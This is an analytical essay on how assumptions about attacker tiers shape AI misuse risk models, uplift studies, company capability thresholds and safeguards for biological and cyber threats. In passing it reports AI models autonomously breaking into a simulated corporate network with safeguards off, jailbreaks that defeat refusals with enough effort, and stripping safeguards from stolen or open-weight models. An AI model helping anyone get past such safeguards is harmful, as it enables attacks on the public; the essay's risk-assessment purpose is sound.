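The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. The differences between groups were not statistically significant, but the virologists' large errors are a reason for caution about models that depend on specialists. A modeller who used the virologists' median for novices' success without AI would have overestimated the novice tier's risk by a factor of more than four. Forecasters can be less wrong about a tier's uplift than about its baseline, as the virologists were. Their medians for success with and without AI imply a 1.3-fold improvement,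 and the superforecasters' imply a twofold one, but there was no improvement.

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the forecasters learned the results and re-estimated the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Evidently, many of them did not think the risk depended mainly on novices' laboratory skill.

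Their answers about hypothetical trials give a rough idea of how much of the risk they attribute to novices. Their median estimate of the chance of an outbreak was 0.3% if 5% of participants succeeded at the core tasks and 1.3% if 50% did, so a tenfold rise in success multiplied the total risk by 4.3. The formula for a change to one tier, 1 + share × (k − 1) with k = 10, then implies that novices account for 37% of the risk in the 5% case.

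The 2025 biorisk survey implies a much lower share for novices. The median expert's risk estimate rose from 0.3% to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus. If non-experts' success rate starts at 1%, that is a fiftyfold rise, and their implied share is about 6%, compared with 24% for people without PhDs in Righetti's model. The forecasters' reasoning may not have matched the formula, and their totals include laboratory accidents, but the two surveys clearly don't support a single figure for the novices' share.

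### Novices at a computer

A second study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), found a large benefit from AI. It gave 57 biology novices questions and problems from eight sets of tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert results. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI.

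The AI models came from the same period as those in the laboratory trial, so better models do not explain the difference. The computer tasks tested what people could find out, work out or program. In the laboratory, participants also had to handle cells, notice when a step had gone wrong and repeat it in time, so a person who answers four times as many questions correctly may still fail at the experiment.

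Suppose a novice has a 20% chance of working out what to do and a 5% chance of then carrying it out, for an overall chance of 1%. If AI quadruples the first chance, the overall chance rises to 4%. But if the novice already had a 90% chance of working out what to do, perfect advice would raise the overall chance only from 4.5% to 5%. A modeller therefore can't just multiply the chance of laboratory success by 4.16.

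A score on a set of questions is more relevant to inputs that depend on knowledge and planning. In Righetti's model, those include part of operational success and the choice of a virus that could cause an epidemic. Even for these inputs, the score doesn't translate directly into a probability.

Zhang and colleagues also found that AI models working alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices weren't getting all the help the models could provide. A user more skilled with AI, or an AI agent that needs less from its user, could close that gap. This matters for tiers defined by education, because skill at using AI may not rise with education.

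The participants came from two backgrounds that resemble Righetti's lower tiers. Ten had studied subjects such as English or philosophy, and 47 had studied STEM subjects and could program. But the first group did written and multiple-choice tasks while the second did coding tasks, so the study can't show which background gains more from AI.

### A simulated company network

Cyber evaluations increasingly test AI with no human attacker. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), two OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network in every completed run without human help. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. The institute gave the network, Zero Energy, stronger security than its previous simulated networks and did not deliberately leave a way in.

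Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the model succeeded in all 12 attempts on one network, at a median cost of $168. Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The 12 successes are statistically compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78% on this network, and they are much weaker evidence of the success rate across different companies.

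The test conditions also made the task easier than a real attack. OpenAI's usual cyber safeguards were off, no security team was watching, and a set-up mistake gave the models extra access at the start. The result is good evidence that AI can do the technical work of getting through a hardened network when it starts with that access. A modeller can't use it as the probability that a whole attack succeeds, because that also depends on gaining initial access and avoiding defenders who respond.

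AI models still improved quickly. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on a smaller and less well-defended test network at the AI Security Institute, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Experts' 2025 estimates of attackers' capability could be far out of date by the end of 2026.

### Do budgets still describe attacker tiers?

On RAND's scale, an amateur has up to $1,000 and several days for an operation. A $168 run that takes hours fits within both limits. At an illustrative wage of $100 an hour, $168 would buy less than two hours of a professional's time.

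The scale's budget columns make sense when money mainly buys skilled labour. A gang with $1 million can hire ten professionals, while an amateur with $1,000 can't hire one. If the amateur can buy much of the same work from an AI system for $168, the gang's extra money mostly buys more attempts. The table shows the chance of at least one success if an attacker spends the whole OC budget on $168 runs. The success rates are invented, and the calculation assumes runs are independent.

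| Chance of success per run | OC1: 5 runs | OC2: 59 runs | OC3: 5,952 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 6% | Nearly 100% |
| 1% | 5% | 45% | Nearly 100% |
| 10% | 41% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

While AI is unreliable, a bigger budget still gives the higher tiers an advantage because it pays for thousands of tries. Once one try in ten succeeds, a lone professional's budget is almost as good as a syndicate's for breaking into a single network. The syndicate can still attack many more victims, so its budget would affect the number of attacks more than the chance that each one succeeds. Treating the tries as independent probably overstates the value of repeating them, since defenders may notice the first few and a model may keep failing for the same reason.

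Access to a capable model without safeguards could then matter more than money. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, the AI Security Institute found that freely downloadable models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at cyber tasks. The downloadable models are also much cheaper to run, and users can easily bypass their safeguards. If that lag holds, amateurs could have a model like GPT-6.2 Astra by about the middle of 2027. Until then, attackers who can steal such a model, defeat its safeguards or build their own would have an advantage.

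Human expertise still seems to matter in the top attacker tier. The security company Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39% of "Hard" challenges but no "Elite" ones in tests on real software and hardware. An attacker who needs new methods at the "Elite" level may still need a team of specialists, as RAND's OC5 description assumes.

The same results cast doubt on the SaferAI models' assumption that an AI system able to solve one benchmark task can solve all the easier ones. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the Easy challenges, 30% of the Medium ones and 39% of the Hard ones. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better as the labels became harder, at 14%, 15% and 17%. If the tasks that are hard for AI differ from those that are hard for people, AI could give an amateur some of a syndicate's abilities but leave the amateur unable to do something most professionals find routine.

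RAND's levels remain useful for describing attackers' infrastructure, time and existing access, none of which the $168 covers. A modeller could keep those descriptions and replace the single budget with separate inputs for computing, human labour and access to AI. Testing attackers of different skill levels on the same network, with and without AI, would show how much skill and AI each matter.

### Skill and team size in past cases

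Experiments use volunteers, so evidence about people who really intend harm has to come from past cases. Righetti uses a database of 581 attempts by terrorists to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Subtracting the individuals from his totals leaves everyone else, presumably mostly groups, for comparison.

| Attempts that obtained a weapon | Individuals | Everyone else |
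|---|---|---|
| All types of weapon | 21 of 82 (26%) | 242 of 499 (48%) |
| Biological weapons | 10 of 48 (21%) | 16 of 82 (20%) |

Groups succeeded nearly twice as often as individuals overall, but no more often with biological weapons. The biological result doesn't show that team size is unimportant for making a virus, because 35 of the 48 individual cases involved toxins, which are poisons and not infectious agents. The database also probably misses many failures, since failed plots may never be noticed. If failures by individuals are easier to miss than failures by groups, the individuals' success rate is more inflated than the groups'.

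Evidence about education is thinner. The database's compilers knew the education level in only about half the cases. At least half of those people had been to university, so the true share could be anywhere from about a quarter to three quarters or more. A degree in any subject counts, so the figures can't show whether biology PhDs are ten times as willing to attack as people with STEM bachelor's degrees, as Righetti assumes.

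Larger teams also have a disadvantage, because they tend to be caught sooner. Smith and colleagues (2015), whom Righetti cites, found that lone terrorists in the United States went an average of 1,900 days between their first preparations and their arrest, compared with 370 days for groups. Four in five lone terrorists lasted more than a year, but only half of the groups did. Some of the lone terrorists may have done very little in that time, which would have made them harder to catch.

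In Righetti's model, a lone attacker and a group of five with the same education have the same chance of avoiding the police. If the arrest figures apply to biological plots, AI that let one person do the work of a group would both raise that person's ability and avoid the extra risk of arrest that comes with recruiting others. An estimate based only on skill would miss the second effect.

Attribution is also a problem for cyberattacks, because a tier model depends on data about which tier of attacker was responsible. The attacker's tier is unknown or only tentative for nine of the 17 major worms in the dataset that Halstead and Righetti used.

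### Inputs that these studies did not measure

Neither biology trial measured how much AI helps trained biologists in a laboratory. But if AI left PhDs' success rate at 20% instead of doubling it, Righetti's estimate with AI would fall only from 1.1% to 1.0% a year. A longer trial of the full process, with current models and people who have STEM bachelor's degrees, would test the assumption that adds most to the estimate.

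Hong and colleagues gave all participants the same materials and had them work independently, so the trial did not test the effect of money or team size. Researchers could vary both by giving some participants a larger budget and letting others work in groups of three or five. They could also record when people stop trying, although a volunteer's reasons for giving up may have little in common with a terrorist's.

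Willingness is much harder to study, and no laboratory trial can test Righetti's assumption that AI doubles it in the two lower tiers. Righetti suggests that police and intelligence agencies may hold private data on willingness. They may, for example, know of abandoned plots that never became public.

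## How does the assumed attacker affect thresholds and safeguards?

AI companies set capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability that call for extra safeguards. Where a company sets a threshold depends on which attackers it has in mind, because the same improvement in an AI system can add a lot of risk from one tier of attacker and very little from another.

### One harm limit, two tiers

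Suppose a company decides that an AI system may add at most $100 million of expected harm a year. Let L be that limit, A the number of attempts a year, p the baseline chance of success and D the damage per success. A tier reaches the limit when its chance of success has changed by:

Increase in the chance of success = L / (A × D)

Ratio of new chance to old = 1 + L / (A × p × D)

The table applies these formulas to two invented tiers.

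| | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 1,000 | 10 |
| Baseline chance of success | 0.001% | 2% |
| Damage per success | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Baseline expected annual harm | $10 million | $200 million |
| Chance of success at the limit | 0.011% | 3% |
| Increase needed | 0.01 percentage points | 1 percentage point |
| Ratio needed | 11 | 1.5 |

Experts would reach the limit first if AI multiplied everyone's chance of success by the same factor, but novices would reach it first if AI added the same number of percentage points to everyone's chance, because novices make 100 times as many attempts.

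Some tiers of attacker can never reach the limit, however much a model helps them. If a state makes one attempt per century and already has an 80% chance of success, making success certain would add only $2 million a year in expected harm.

The next table shows three AI systems of increasing ability.

| AI system | Novices' success multiplied by | Experts' success multiplied by | Harm added by novices | Harm added by experts | Total added |
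|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1.2 | $20 million | $40 million | $60 million |
| B | 8 | 1.4 | $70 million | $80 million | $150 million |
| C | 12 | 1.45 | $110 million | $90 million | $200 million |

A company that considered only experts would release all three systems. One that considered only novices would release A and B but not C. One that added the two tiers together would release only A, because at B the tiers reach the limit together, though neither does by itself.

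No company could measure these changes directly. A trial would need nearly 4,000 experts per group to reliably detect a rise from 2% to 3%, and roughly 100,000 novices per group to detect a rise from 0.001% to 0.011%. Companies instead test parts of an attack and judge what the results imply for each tier.

### Attackers in company thresholds

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a report from UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, compares the cyber thresholds that companies had published by January 2026. The table summarises four of them.

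| Company and level | Attacker | What the AI would have to make possible |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Critical | Someone with an undergraduate-level understanding of hacking | Finding valuable new software flaws and automating attacks that use them |
| Microsoft, High | Low- to medium-skilled | Highly disruptive or destructive attacks |
| Microsoft, Critical | Low-skilled | Finding and exploiting major flaws |
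| Microsoft, Critical (alternative) | Well-resourced expert | New and effective strategies against hardened targets |
| Magic, Critical | Malicious expert | Finding new flaws or breaking critical infrastructure at a tenth of the cost |
| Magic, Critical (also listed) | Talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing | A substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure |
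| OpenAI, High | None specified | Automated attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or automated discovery and use of valuable flaws |
| OpenAI, Critical | None specified | Exploits for unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or new attack strategies given only a goal |

Magic's undergraduate doesn't fit any level of RAND's scale. A single student with a few months is closest to OC2, but the student's $1 million budget is the ceiling for OC3. The threshold describes someone who can buy a lot of AI labour without hiring anyone.

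Jackson and colleagues criticise thresholds that don't specify whether the attacker is a novice or an expert. A company using such a threshold may test without a skilled user and underestimate the risk. They also object to words such as "meaningful" and "significant", which companies can interpret as they like. Google's threshold comes closest to the calculation above because it refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale", but it gives no figure for "severe".

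Many companies also compare a new AI system with existing ones instead of with a world without AI. Jackson and colleagues warn that this can gradually make a dangerous level of risk seem normal. If three successive systems each add $90 million of expected annual harm, each one stays under a $100 million limit when compared with its predecessor, but together they add $270 million.

Companies specify the attacker more often in their biological thresholds. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets its High level at helping novices create known threats and its Critical level partly at helping experts develop new ones. An earlier Anthropic policy concerned people with basic technical backgrounds, such as undergraduate STEM degrees. This group corresponds to the middle tier in Righetti's bioterrorism model. That tier accounts for about a fifth of the risk at baseline and three fifths with AI.

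AI companies' safety frameworks change often. In May, Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons to more closely match the threat it was concerned about. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July, the fifth version that year. In August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its Astra model (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). Later that month, the company was rewriting its framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

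### What the $100 billion and $1 billion figures govern

Thresholds also depend on how much harm an incident must cause to count. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers "severe harm", meaning that thousands of people are killed or gravely injured, or that economic losses run to hundreds of billions of dollars. The $100 billion figure often used for this standard is a rounded lower bound. OpenAI uses the standard to decide which AI capabilities to track, not to set an acceptable amount of expected harm.

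California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) sets a much lower harm threshold. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers a single incident in which an AI model materially contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. Large AI developers must address such risks in the safety frameworks they publish, but they choose their own capability thresholds. The law does not ban a model because its forecast damage exceeds $1 billion.

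The law's definition also depends on what the AI does. It covers expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, whoever receives it. For cyberattacks, it requires the AI to act without meaningful human oversight. If a hacker used AI to write a worm and then released it, the attack might cause $10 billion of damage and still fall outside the definition, because a person directed it.

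xAI uses similar numbers for a narrower purpose. According to Jackson and colleagues, its framework defines catastrophic malicious use as more than 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism against critical infrastructure.

OpenAI (2026) describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond what the law requires. A separate document, the Frontier Governance Framework, explains how OpenAI's practices fit with California's law and the European Union's code of practice. Readers therefore need to check which document a harm figure comes from before treating it as OpenAI's standard.

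None of these figures is a risk limit, because none includes a probability. But the size of incident a company chooses affects which attackers it considers. A worm as costly as NotPetya would cause more than $1 billion in damage but far less than $100 billion. Few attackers less capable than a state could cause a $100 billion blackout, so a company concerned only with incidents that large could reasonably ignore most criminals. It would still have to consider novices in biology, because an epidemic that killed 10,000 people would count as severe harm whoever started it.

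### The phishing example

Jackson and colleagues suggest replacing yes-or-no thresholds with Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of uncertain variables with arrows showing how each one affects the probabilities of others. Their phishing example uses the attacker's profile, the AI's command of language, the credibility of the message and the strength of email filters to estimate the chance that an employee opens a malicious email.

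The network is meant to illustrate the method, not to estimate phishing risk. Some of the evidence collected for it shows why the attacker's profile matters. In an experiment by Heiding and colleagues, 54% of recipients clicked on links in fully automated AI phishing emails. Human experts did about as well, while traditional phishing emails got 12%. On those figures, AI multiplies an unskilled attacker's click rate by 4.5 and leaves an expert's roughly unchanged, though it could save the expert a lot of time.

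The average effect depends on who sends the emails. If unskilled attackers send 90% of them and experts send 10%, AI raises the average click rate from 16% to 54%, or 3.3-fold. If each group sends half, AI raises it from 33% to 54%, or 1.6-fold. OpenAI's 2023 draft framework treated a doubling of attackers' productivity on important cyber tasks as high risk, though OpenAI later dropped this measure. A company that applied the same twofold threshold to click rates would add safeguards if it assumed the first mix of attackers but not if it assumed the second, even though the AI system is the same.

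Analysts can also use a Bayesian network to reason from an outcome back to its likely causes. With the first mix, experts sent 33% of the emails that people clicked on when attackers had no AI, and 10% when they did.

Defences can matter more than either the AI or the attacker. Heiding and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected 97.25% of phishing emails and raised no false alarms. A filter that blocked phishing emails at that rate would cut the click rate for AI-written emails from 54% to about 1.5% (54% × 2.75%), an eighth of the rate for traditional emails with no filter. Real attackers would adapt to the filter, and many organisations would not have one.

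The number of attacks is harder to connect to AI or to a tier of attacker. The Anti-Phishing Working Group counted about 275,000 attacks in the second quarter of 2020 and 1.13 million in the same quarter of 2025. Those totals don't show how many of the extra attacks used AI, or whether they came from new or existing attackers. Jackson and colleagues suggest measuring uplift at several levels of expertise to estimate how many attackers would move up a level.

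### Should companies focus on novices?

Novices are numerous and often fail without AI, so it could help them a lot. States have less to gain from some capabilities. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* points out that states have long been able to find or buy exploits for flaws unknown to defenders. Respondents to the worm survey also worried about lone professionals because there are many of them and they show less restraint than leading states.

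Hersman and Nelson object that a focus on lone individuals neglects states and terrorist groups. They think companies can't correct this alone, because governments hold the classified intelligence about who wants these weapons. Governments, however, lack the companies' data on suspicious users. Hersman and Nelson propose partnerships in which people with security clearances would examine the intelligence and the user data together.

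They also argue that someone who uses AI to explore a chemical or explosive attack today may be rehearsing for a biological one. A company that looked only for attempts to start a pandemic would miss this warning sign. AI could also help people evade export controls and conceal their activity, which a test of its laboratory advice would not measure.

Mauroni doubts that such partnerships will happen, and thinks intelligence agencies could act against particular groups more easily than governments could regulate AI. Some past evidence counts against his doubts about terrorists' motivation. *Terrorists and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Bergen, 2026) describes a 2003 fatwa in which a militant Saudi cleric approved the use of weapons of mass destruction against large numbers of American civilians. The fatwa is evidence that some extremists were willing to use these weapons more than 20 years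 ago, but it doesn't do much to show whether any group has both the ability and the intention now.

In the two-tier example, the strength of Hersman and Nelson's objection depends on how often skilled attackers try. With ten expert attempts a year, a 1.5-fold improvement is enough to reach the limit, and a company that tested only novices could easily miss it. With one attempt a year, reaching the limit would take a sixfold improvement. Neither Hersman and Nelson nor Mauroni estimate how many attempts experts make, but all three expect intelligence agencies to know more about this than AI companies do.

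### Which attackers does a safeguard stop?

Halstead and Righetti asked the respondents in their worm survey to compare three ways of releasing an AI system that can write elite exploits:

- **Unrestricted release:** anyone can download the system, and it has no safeguards.
- **Restricted access:** companies keep such systems on their own servers, train them to refuse requests for exploits and try to block jailbreaks, which are ways of getting round the refusals.
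- **Early access for defenders:** Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Google and three vetted groups of security researchers get an unrestricted version for four months, after which anyone can download it.

The median expert and the median superforecaster both expected restricted access and early access to reduce the risk of a $10 billion worm, compared with unrestricted release. Individual answers varied widely, and some respondents expected only a small reduction. There was no clear consensus among respondents on which policy was best.

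Respondents generally thought restricted access would hinder TA1 and TA2 attackers most, since more sophisticated ones could get past the protections. This partly follows from how Halstead and Righetti defined the policy. In their scenario, five specialists working for a week can't find a jailbreak that works across many topics, but ten working for two months can. The larger group resembles RAND's description of an OC3 operation, which has ten professionals working for several months. The companies' security would likely stop most individual hackers from stealing the system, but it was not designed to stop a determined, well-resourced group.

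The value of such a safeguard therefore depends on how much of the risk comes from weak attackers. The next table uses the version of the worm model in which AI helps TA2 to TA5 with the whole worm. It again assumes $10 billion of damage per attack, and it assumes that each safeguard returns the tiers it stops to their baseline ability.

| Source of estimates | Marginal risk, no safeguard | Safeguard stops TA2 | Safeguard stops TA2 and TA3 |
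|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | $2.5 billion | $0.6 billion | $0.3 billion |
| Experts | $5.2 billion | $4.9 billion | $3.4 billion |
| Superforecasters | $6.3 billion | $6.0 billion | $0.5 billion |

Stopping TA2 removes about three quarters of the marginal risk on the authors' figures, but only 5% or 6% on the superforecasters' and experts' figures. The superforecasters think criminal and terrorist groups are very willing to release a worm, so on their figures a safeguard removes little of the marginal risk unless it also stops TA3. On the experts' figures, most of the marginal risk remains even if a safeguard stops both, because it comes from states. The table counts only the first attack of the year, so it leaves out the benefit of preventing a TA2 attack in a year when someone else attacks anyway.

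A safeguard that stops TA2 from using the AI directly may not keep that tier at its baseline. Many respondents worried that sophisticated attackers would steal an AI system, remove its safeguards and sell elite exploits as a service. A lone professional could then buy exploits that the original AI would have refused to write.

The survey's restricted-access policy also assumes that freely downloadable systems are no better than those of August 2024. If they are instead several months behind the best closed systems, one company's restrictions mainly delay weak attackers. Halstead and Righetti therefore suggest that companies setting thresholds consider expected harm over only about 6 to 12 months. A delay can still be valuable if defenders use it to fix flaws.

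Early access works differently, because a patch stops attackers in every tier from using the flaw. The benefit depends on how many flaws defenders find and how quickly users install the patches. Several respondents thought four months might be too short, and some argued that the later unrestricted release would cancel much of the benefit. Halstead and Righetti cite a Microsoft figure that users install 80% to 90% of Windows patches within a month. In a survey cited by IAPS, only 15% of organisations running industrial equipment installed patches at least monthly. A four-month head start could therefore protect most Windows computers but leave many power stations and factories exposed.

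### What should a risk estimate disclose?

A company that reported only System B's total, $150 million against a limit of $100 million, would leave out most of what its readers need. It should also report that novices add $70 million and experts add $80 million, so readers can see that a safeguard that stopped either every novice or every expert would bring the total below the limit.

The company should also report how far each input would have to change to reverse its decision. Jackson and colleagues recommend a similar analysis to find which variables matter most and to set intermediate limits before the final one. The table shows the change needed for three of System B's inputs, with invented ranges.

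| Input | Central value | Plausible range | Value at which the total equals the limit | Could this input alone change the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice attempts per year | 1,000 | 100–10,000 | 286 | Yes |
| Expert attempts per year | 10 | 5–20 | 3.75 | No |
| Damage per success | $1 billion | $0.8–3 billion | $0.67 billion | No |

Experts cause more of the added harm than novices do, but the company would learn more from finding out how many novices make attempts. No plausible number of expert attempts would reverse the decision if the other inputs stayed at their central values.

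Changing more than one input at once can still reverse the decision. If experts make only five attempts a year and each success causes $0.8 billion of damage, the total falls to $88 million and System B passes. The company should therefore also disclose which plausible combinations of inputs would change its decision.
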